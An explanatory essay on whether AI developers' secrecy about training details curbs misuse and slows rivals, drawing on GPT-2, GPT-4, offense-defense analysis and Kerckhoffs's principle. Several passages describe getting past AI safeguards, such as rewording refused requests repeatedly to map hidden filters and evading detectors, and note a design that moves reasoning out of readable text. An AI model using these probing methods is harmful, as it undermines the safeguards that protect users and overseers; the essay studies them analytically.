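# Withholding technical details of frontier AI models: its effect on misuse and competition, compared with public demonstrations and open-weight releases

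## What a developer can withhold, and what the public still sees

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish little about how they do it. The usual reasons are that rivals could copy the work and that malicious people could misuse it. But these companies also sell access to their models, publish test scores and announce what the models have achieved, and some developers post finished models online for anyone to download. So the public learns a good deal even when a developer is secretive, and how much the secrecy achieves depends on what the developer withholds and from whom.

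### How a large language model comes about

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its core is an artificial neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, compares its prediction for each token with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the network does this well, which seems to require much of what people would ordinarily call knowledge.

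A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give answers that people would rate highly. Developers of recent models also give them many problems and reinforce the chains of reasoning that lead to right answers. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the business, in what he acknowledges is a simplification, as building a large computer, pre-training a model on a large dataset, and then drawing out its abilities with other techniques.

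Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it. Leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The same work would take one such chip more than 6,000 years. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI spoke of more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, Constellation Research reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Someone who knew exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-4 would therefore still need a very large computer to reproduce it, while someone with a copy of the weights would need only enough hardware to run it.

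### What can stay secret, and who could use it

The most basic thing a developer can hide is a capability's existence. In November 2026, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. As long as a company keeps such a model secret, outsiders lack an existence proof, the knowledge that someone has already achieved the capability. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but limited access to roughly 50 partners, saying its hacking abilities made it too dangerous for public release, as Big Technology reported in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*.

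A developer can also describe how it made the model, in more or less detail. If it says "We used reinforcement learning from human feedback", it has disclosed a general method. The technical details are what an engineer would need to repeat the work: the architecture (how the artificial neurons are arranged), the size (how many weights there are), the data, the computing power, the settings and the exact training algorithm. The code is the software that carries all this out. Companies now normally disclose the method without disclosing the rest.

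Publishing the weights is a separate decision, and it does not disclose everything about a model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones whose developers release the trained weights and the code for running them but withhold the training data. Outsiders can run and modify such a model but cannot fully retrace how it was made. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the related point that the risks and benefits of a release depend on which components the developer makes public.

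Developers can also limit access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, access for other companies' software, downloadable weights and fully open. For misuse, the biggest step is the one to downloadable weights. Before that step, the model runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch what users do, refuse requests and close accounts. The developer can no longer do any of this once people have the weights on their own machines.

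Finally, a developer can withhold how its safeguards work, including the training that makes a model refuse, the separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the rules for flagging an account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model in two forms, of which Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can announce that such a block exists without explaining how it recognises a forbidden request, since somebody who knew that could word the request to get past the block.

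The table gives a rough judgement, based on the costs above, of what three kinds of outsider would gain if a developer disclosed each item. A "well-funded group" means something like a criminal organisation or a state agency that can pay for chips and engineers but does not already build frontier models.

| What the developer discloses | Malicious user without computing power | Well-funded group | Rival laboratory |
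|---|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | An idea to try on whatever tools are at hand | A reason to spend money on it | Evidence that the goal is reachable |
| The general method | Almost nothing | A starting point | A direction for its own research |
| The technical details | Almost nothing | Useful, given chips and skilled staff | Fewer failed experiments |
| The training code | Almost nothing | Months of engineering saved, perhaps | Some savings, though it has its own code |
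| The weights | The model itself, if it fits on cheap or rented hardware | The model itself, with the means to retrain it | A finished model to study and build on |
| Access on the developer's servers | Direct use, within the safeguards | Direct use, possibly through many accounts | A way to test the model and to train its own on the outputs |
| The workings of the safeguards | Hints for getting round them | The same, with more effort behind it | Protections worth copying |

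Of the items in this table, developers guard technical details most consistently. Yet these details are nearly useless to the person most people picture when they hear the word "misuse", someone with a laptop and bad intentions. They are most useful to a rival laboratory, which already has the chips and staff.

### Misuse and competitive acceleration are different problems

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of a model by a person, group or state. Competitive acceleration is when rivals build comparable or stronger models sooner than they otherwise would. A measure that reduces one may have no effect on the other, though discussions of secrecy often conflate them.

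OpenAI refused to state the number of weights in GPT-4. It put the model on sale right away to ChatGPT subscribers and businesses, as Kahn (2023) reported in the Fortune article *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*. A fraudster who wanted help with a convincing email needed a subscription and some way past the model's refusals. Knowing the number of weights would not have helped him. It would have been very useful to a rival planning its own training run, since it bears on how many chips to buy and how much data to collect. Keeping the number secret could therefore slow the rival a little, but it would not hinder the fraudster.

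The best reason to think that withholding technical details might affect misuse is that those details can help competitors. If they help a rival catch up sooner, and that rival guards its model carelessly or publishes the weights, fraudsters will eventually benefit too. The strength of this effect depends on how long the details stay secret and how much they speed up anyone who learns them.

### The GPT-4 report of March 2023

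The current practice of withholding technical details took shape publicly with the release of GPT-4. Before then, OpenAI had disclosed less with each generation but still published some details. According to ZDNET's *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure*, the company described the architecture of the first GPT in detail in 2018, gave somewhat less detail about GPT-2 and at first withheld the trained model, and still published technical specifications for GPT-3, which it offered only through a cloud service.

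This ended with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company withheld the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard network design for language models), pre-trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. ZDNET wrote that a casual observer could have guessed these details.

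Stanford researchers later checked GPT-4 against a long list of transparency questions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) records no points for disclosing the size or sources of the data, the computing power, the type and number of chips, or the duration of the project. OpenAI did earn points for naming Microsoft as the owner of the hardware, describing the stages of training, and explaining how it had filtered erotic text out of the data.

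OpenAI did, however, disclose a lot about what the model could do, including its results on more than thirty exams. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. OpenAI also published poor results, such as GPT-4's ranking below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

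OpenAI also made a claim of a more technical kind, that it could predict parts of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The quantity it predicted was the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token. Its researchers trained small models by the same methods and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $a$ and $b$ describe how the loss falls as $C$ grows, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. They extended the curve to the size of GPT-4 shortly after the large run had begun, using none of its partial results, and by their account the prediction was very accurate. They did something similar for a set of programming problems, working from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. On the published graphs they scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which hides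 how much computing power that was.

A competitor could not learn the size of GPT-4's training run from what OpenAI published, but it could learn that the largest run of its day had gone according to plan, which is useful to know before spending a fortune on the next one. It could also learn that the model's exam performance came mostly from pre-training, since the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after training on human feedback. OpenAI staff told Kahn that the larger model size and larger amount of data seemed to be part of why GPT-4 made fewer factual errors. They also said that refining the model had taken about six months and that they had used GPT-4 itself to generate some of the material for this.

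OpenAI said it withheld the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did not explain there how knowing the number of chips, for example, could help someone cause harm. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once the models' capabilities could easily be very harmful.

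This is one man's account in one interview, but it is easier to believe because he put safety, the more flattering reason, second. He also favored secrecy. Silicon Republic (2023) quotes him as saying that the company had been "wrong" to share its research in earlier years.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Models have since developed capabilities something like those Sutskever had in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The card covers safety tests at length and safeguards in broad terms. It contains one sentence on the data, about "diverse datasets" and filtering, and one paragraph on training, about reinforcement learning,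 that would fit any of OpenAI's recent reasoning models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a similar balance. Its sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page, while it reports on a wide range of evaluations.

European rules have led developers to disclose a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the EU's AI Act, gives the size of the training data only in bands: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. In the section for the most relevant internet domains, OpenAI listed categories such as research repositories and government resources instead of domains. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026) follows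 the same form. Overall, though, disclosure has declined, and the average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year.

Outsiders guess at some of the details that developers withhold. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) repeated reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that moves part of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. Later that month, the machine-learning writer Raschka still classed Astra's use of this design as a rumour. By contrast, OpenAI openly advertised Astra's performance on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of writing software exploits.

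The one real exception is the November 2026 essay, in which OpenAI published its internal figures for log-perplexity, the same kind of quantity as the loss in the GPT-4 report. They run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 through 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models (lower is better). Laboratories normally treat such numbers as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki conceded that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but argued that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Rivals cannot learn from the figures how to match them. Pachocki's use of safety to justify disclosure contrasts with the view of his predecessor, Sutskever, who had expected safety to become a reason to disclose less.

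Developers withhold technical details but publicly demonstrate what their models can do, and some also release the weights. How much does withholding the details reduce misuse and slow competitors, and how large are those effects compared with what people can still get from the demonstrations and open weights?

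## Whether withholding technical details prevents misuse

For a developer to prevent misuse by withholding technical details, four things have to be true:

1. Someone who wants to do harm with AI does not yet have the capability to do it.
2. What stops him is that he does not know how the developer made its model.
3. He has no easier route to the same capability, such as hosted access or downloaded weights.
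4. The secrecy hinders attackers more than it hinders the people who defend against them.

Each of these is true of some people. It is much harder to find someone of whom all four are true.

### Whom the missing detail would stop

Someone who wants to break into a company's network may well lack the skill to find a security flaw himself. If he pays for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers and asks it for help, he has to get past the model's refusals, like the fraudster who wanted GPT-4's help with an email. Knowing the technical details would not help him do that.

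Withholding technical details might hinder a group that runs downloaded weights on its own hardware. Nobody can refuse this group's requests, so it lacks only the capabilities that frontier models have and open models don't. Some of that gap comes from pre-training on a scale the group could not afford even with full instructions. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's review of GPT-2, noted that people often build specialised systems by training an existing model further, which takes less data and computing power than starting from scratch. So if a laboratory published an exact recipe for teaching an existing model to find security flaws, the group might be able to use it. Such a recipe is probably the best example of a technical detail worth withholding from non-state actors, though the group could also wait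 for somebody to release better weights.

The argument that withholding technical details prevents misuse applies best to a state that can train its own model. Such a state has chips and engineers, and a detail such as the right mixture of training data could save it months of failed experiments. Using a foreign company's hosted model is not a full substitute, because the company could monitor what the state's agents typed. But engineers skilled enough to use the detail may also be able to work it out themselves, and the state could use spies to steal it or start from downloaded weights. Secrecy would therefore mostly delay such a state, and the length of the delay would depend on how soon the detail leaked or was rediscovered.

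Finally, some people probe a model's safeguards to get the answers they are meant to block. The technical details that would help them most are those of how the safeguards work. A developer can withhold these while publishing everything about how it trained the model, or do the reverse. But these people can more easily use trial and error, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards, than learn those details.

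### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

These examples provide little evidence about whether secrecy hurts attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for this question, which assesses whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse of it. The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so its result is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

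Shevlane and Dafoe began with what an attacker gains from a publication. The most important factor is what they call counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication. He might discover it himself, learn it from other attackers, or get it from another research group that publishes the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to disregard this last possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but an estimate of what one company's withholding achieves has to include publication by rivals, which would undo it whatever the field ought to do.

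An attacker also has to be able to use what he reads, which depends on three things:

- **Receptiveness:** whether he will come across the research and understand it.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the publication contains all he needs, or whether he must add a large investment of his own.
- **Transferability:** whether he can turn defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying a detector in order to evade it.

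The technical details of a frontier model do badly on sufficiency, since the reader would still need thousands of expensive chips.

Publication therefore most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and pointed out that it differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight helps very capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, because the very capable ones could reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot pay for training. By this reasoning, the zone for a frontier model's technical details contains some states and large companies and hardly anyone else.

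The same two questions apply to defenders, namely whether they already have the knowledge and whether they can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe added three more: how many extra people will look for a solution once they learn of the danger, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install the repair automatically over the internet. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well know about one already. It therefore makes sense to publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it.

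In other fields, publishing technical details favors attackers more. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The imbalance is greater still for nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against them.

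Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the case for disclosure in software applies to AI, mainly because so much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The scheme worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can change. They did not expect detectors to solve the problem either, because attackers can train their systems to evade them, and detecting fake voices might require somebody to monitor everyone's calls. They also thought that the companies with the most to defend, such as Facebook, employed enough AI researchers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, so publication would help defenders less. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

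This is persuasive for fake voices and fake news. It is less persuasive for hacking, which became a leading worry about AI in 2026, because those attacks do exploit software flaws, which defenders can patch. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, while the previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source groups so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. They needed to use the model to do this, but they didn't need to know how Anthropic had trained it. So technical details don't help attackers or defenders much in the short run. The fourth premise may be true, but the advantage it describes is small.

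### Kerckhoffs's principle and secrecy about safeguards

People who object to secrecy in AI often quote the slogan "no security through obscurity." The idea goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about its design. Only the key, which users can change, has to be secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system."

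Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, asked what AI developers could learn from this tradition. They granted that hiding a design helps a little, since an attacker must first work out what he is attacking, but they objected to relying on it. Developers who do so may feel safer than they are, and they lose the help of outsiders who would have found their mistakes. Computer security now depends heavily on such outsiders, and many companies pay them to report flaws. The paper also includes a caveat from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people really study it and developers promptly fix the flaws they find.

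Kerckhoffs's principle is about systems that protect something, so it applies well to a model's safeguards but badly to the technical details of its training. Publishing a cipher lets experts look for weaknesses that its designers can then fix. The fear about publishing GPT-4's architecture is that someone will use it to build a similar model, not that they will find a weakness to exploit. In that respect the architecture is like the centrifuge blueprint. Hall and colleagues themselves saw only limited parallels where misuse is concerned. Security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging, despite its use by criminals, because it also protects dissidents and journalists, but Hall and colleagues said that such judgements depend on the context.

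In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain when computer experts are right to distrust secrecy and when soldiers are right to say that "loose lips sink ships". As Shevlane and Dafoe summarised him, openness suits software because its flaws are hard to hide and because news of them prompts programmers to fix them. An army gains no comparable benefit from publishing a map of its minefields. In a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire distinguished this question from whether secrecy helps a company against its competitors.

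Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a variable in Swire's model, $L$, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. When someone asks a chatbot for something forbidden, $L$ is high because he sees at once whether it refuses. He can reword the request and try again hundreds of times, gradually learning what the developer has tried to hide. $L$ is lower if the developer quietly records the requests and closes the account a week later, because the attacker cannot tell which request led to the closure. Keeping the rules for flagging accounts secret is therefore probably more useful than hiding the workings of a refusal that every user can test.

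The security practitioner Dave Aitel objected to Swire's claim that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. Aitel (2004) asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and contrasted this with the theft of a chair, which the owner would notice. For AI, this is an argument for hosted access, which at least leaves the developer a record of what people tried.

A developer could follow Kerckhoffs by publishing the general design of its safeguards and how well they did in tests, while keeping secret the weights of the programs that screen requests, which would serve as the "key". The analogy is imperfect because a screening program is harder to replace than a cipher's key. Hall and colleagues also noted that once people know the measure by which an AI system makes its decisions, they start to game it, which makes the system less useful. They knew of no good equivalent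 in computer security. But they also found that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage research that would expose weaknesses, which may deter honest researchers but won't stop people with bad intentions.

There is a decent case for some secrecy about safeguards, provided the safeguards would hold up reasonably well without it. That case does not extend to keeping a model's architecture or amount of computing power secret.

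### A calculation with invented numbers

To see how the conditions combine, let $s$ be the share of would-be misusers who would train their own model, $d$ the share of those for whom the withheld detail is decisive, and $t$ the share of the period in which the detail stays secret. The share of misuse that the secrecy prevents is then

$$P = s \times d \times t$$

All the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people and groups would misuse AI at some point over two years, evenly spread, and that 2% of them would train their own model because nothing easier suits them. That makes 20. The withheld detail is decisive for 30% of these, or six. It stays secret for one of the two years, so the secrecy stops three:

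$$P = 0.02 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.003$$

Withholding the detail would stop three of the 1,000 misusers, or 0.3%. If the detail never leaked, withholding it would stop six. Even if everyone who trained a model also depended on the detail, secrecy would stop at most 20, because the other 980 never needed it.

But the few who train their own models may be far more dangerous than the rest. If each of the 20 would do 100 times as much harm as one of the others, the total harm is $20 \times 100 + 980 = 2{,}980$ units, of which the secrecy prevents 300, or about 10%. An argument that withholding details matters for misuse should take this form. Shevlane and Dafoe would warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, but withholding this kind of information hardly affects the less capable ones.

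The calculation overstates the benefit of withholding details by leaving out how secrecy hinders defenders. It also leaves out the chance that a rival who learned the details would publish weights that the other 980 could use, and counting that would make the benefit larger.

### GPT-2: what OpenAI withheld in 2019

OpenAI first withheld a language model over concerns about misuse in February 2019. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and the largest could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, though it often took a few tries. OpenAI released only the smallest model and withheld the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code.

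In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

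OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, stated the model's size, and explained in a footnote that it had chosen the dataset's 8 million web pages by following Reddit links that had earned at least three points from other users. It disclosed less in the GPT-4 report four years later. GPT-2 is therefore mainly a test of withholding weights when much of the training method is public.

In May, OpenAI began what it called a staged release by publishing the version with 355 million weights. It published one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave selected universities and research institutes access to the larger versions so they could study the risks.

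### The replications

By the end of August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University had published their own version of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience with language models. They collected web pages from popular Reddit links, removed duplicates and very short texts, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They hardly changed Grover's settings. They could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its data, and they tried to contact GPT-2's creators without success. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

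Thus these two, at least, did not need the details that OpenAI had withheld. They also published their dataset, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that it was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a version of GPT-2. According to *Addendum*, this took about a week on rented Google hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained that Google's documentation was baffling, an obstacle unrelated to OpenAI's secrecy. He had planned to publish his model but decided against it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

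Spammers might not have been able to do the same. The people who replicated GPT-2 were researchers and technically able students, and the Brown pair had free computing power. But once the Brown students put their weights online, spammers didn't need to replicate anything. Most of the groups that could have published a full-size model chose not to, which delayed public access to one by several months, but a single group that disagreed was enough to end the delay.

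### What OpenAI found, and what others concluded

OpenAI monitored websites and forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into people with little skill, programmers able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. In public forums, they found some discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little understanding of the technology. The team thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that skilled groups are hard to observe, so their finding is weaker evidence about state-sponsored hackers than about amateurs.

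OpenAI's research partners found that GPT-2 could be useful to propagandists. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained it further on extremist writing and used it to generate propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it was only slightly more convincing than the next largest, which was already public.

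Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could replicate it. But the description had been public since February, so by this reasoning no one should ever have expected the weights to stay exclusive for long.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought the secrecy had been harmful. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own fake text. OpenAI's research only partly supports this. Its best detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, but it was based on RoBERTa, a different model that was already public. Training such a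 detector required samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had published a large collection of these in May without releasing the full weights.

A detection accuracy of 95% was also too low. If one post in 100 on a website is machine-written, a detector that errs 5% of the time on both human and machine text would flag about five genuine posts for every fake one. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If defenders could not do much with the model, the critics' strongest argument for releasing it is somewhat weaker.

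The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people relied heavily on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

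Huyen's view fits the evidence best. The withholding lasted nine months and was effective for about six. OpenAI found no misuse of the public models or the Brown replica, so the secrecy probably had little to prevent, unless states were misusing the models undetected. Staged release also did not become the usual practice. Developers instead began testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, according to The Decoder.

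## How long technical details stay secret

The misuse calculation above assumed that a withheld detail stays secret for one year out of two. Nobody has measured this for AI, but economists have long studied how quickly companies in other industries lose their secrets.

### Mansfield's survey

A 1985 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked. The one-year assumption was therefore reasonable by the standards of ordinary industry.

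Rivals who learn the technical details still need time and money to copy a product. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Copying one legally cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and for half of the products the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent, often because the inventor had know-how from long experience with similar products. If a product took two years to develop and a rival learned the details one year after its launch, a rival copying at the average speed would launch its own version about 29 months after the original.

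*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread and found longer lags. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after somebody has used an idea and published the result, so rivals may have known about the idea for years by then.

AI secrets may or may not last longer than those of Mansfield's firms. The user of a hosted model sees only its answers and can't take it apart the way the buyer of a machine can. But an engineer who changes jobs can explain a training trick to the new employer in an afternoon. A year is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

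### What a secret is worth in computing power

A leak matters more if the secret contributed a lot to the model's performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to estimate this contribution from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated the computing power spent on training from the number of weights and the amount of training text. They then fitted the equation

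$$\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and $c$ is the computing power. The left side converts the score to log-odds, a scale with no ceiling at 100%. The term $\delta_t$ is the same for all models released in one period, so it captures techniques the whole field has learned. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from one developer and represents its "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets it consistently get better results than others from the same computing power. The last term, $\varepsilon$, captures what is specific to the individual model.

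Computing power explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity explained 14%, and shared progress explained about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Even among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile used their computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues also converted these effects into equivalent amounts of computing power. An effect of size $\delta$ has the same value as multiplying the computing power by

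$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_c}$$

For shared progress between the first and last periods, $\delta$ was 0.692 and $\beta_c$ was 0.789, so $M$ is about 7.5. This means a developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 score with less than a seventh of the computing power. By the same measure, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times.

The next table breaks down two kinds of improvement. One is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other is the drop in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The numbers are changes in log-odds and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

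| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much computing power as Llama 2, which alone more than accounts for its higher score. The paper's coefficients imply that OpenAI's advantage over Meta in technique was worth only about 2.2 times as much computing power. If that is right, a rival with enough chips could make up for not knowing OpenAI's secrets, though at great expense. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips, such as a Chinese one subject to American export controls, would gain more from learning those secrets.

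Technique was more important for small models. Minitron did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the computing power, and the developer's own technique contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction in computing power was almost 8,000-fold. They pointed out that such savings also make AI cheaper for malicious users. A group training its own model for misuse would work at this smaller scale, so a leaked efficiency technique might help it more than the details of a record-breaking model. But a model that scores 18% on MMLU-Pro is not much of a threat, and the same savings may not apply to dangerous capabilities.

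The figure for OpenAI is uncertain for several reasons. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimates, so their true advantages could be zero or far larger. These companies do not publish the size of their models or the amount of data used to train them, so for 16 models Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates. When they left those models out, computing power remained the main driver at the frontier. They also initially excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. When they added ten of these, computing power became less dominant at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

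The equation also does not separate secret techniques from public ones. A developer's advantage may come from good engineers or from using a stronger model as a teacher, and neither is a secret that somebody could steal in a document. A secret that a company used in only one model would be counted among that model's peculiarities instead. Running a training job on tens of thousands of chips also takes a great deal of unpublished engineering, whose effect the equation attributes to computing power.

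### Rediscovery, publication and staff who leave

A laboratory can lose a secret without a leak, because other researchers work on the same problems and read the same papers. The Brown students replicated GPT-2 this way. Many AI developers also publish a lot of their own work. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before.

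Abiri, a law professor, argues that no country can expect to keep a lead in AI for long. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had around ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. This fall is good evidence that secrecy and a large advantage in chips did not keep the lead from shrinking. The figures don't show how much Chinese laboratories learned from American secrets, since they could also have narrowed the gap through their own research or by distillation.

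Engineers take knowledge with them when they change employers. Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can forbid them to share specific confidential information. As Abiri points out, these do not stop them from using their general skill and experience, including their sense of which approaches are a waste of time. Knowing what doesn't work may be the most valuable knowledge to a rival, because a failed experiment on thousands of chips is expensive and laboratories rarely publish their failures.

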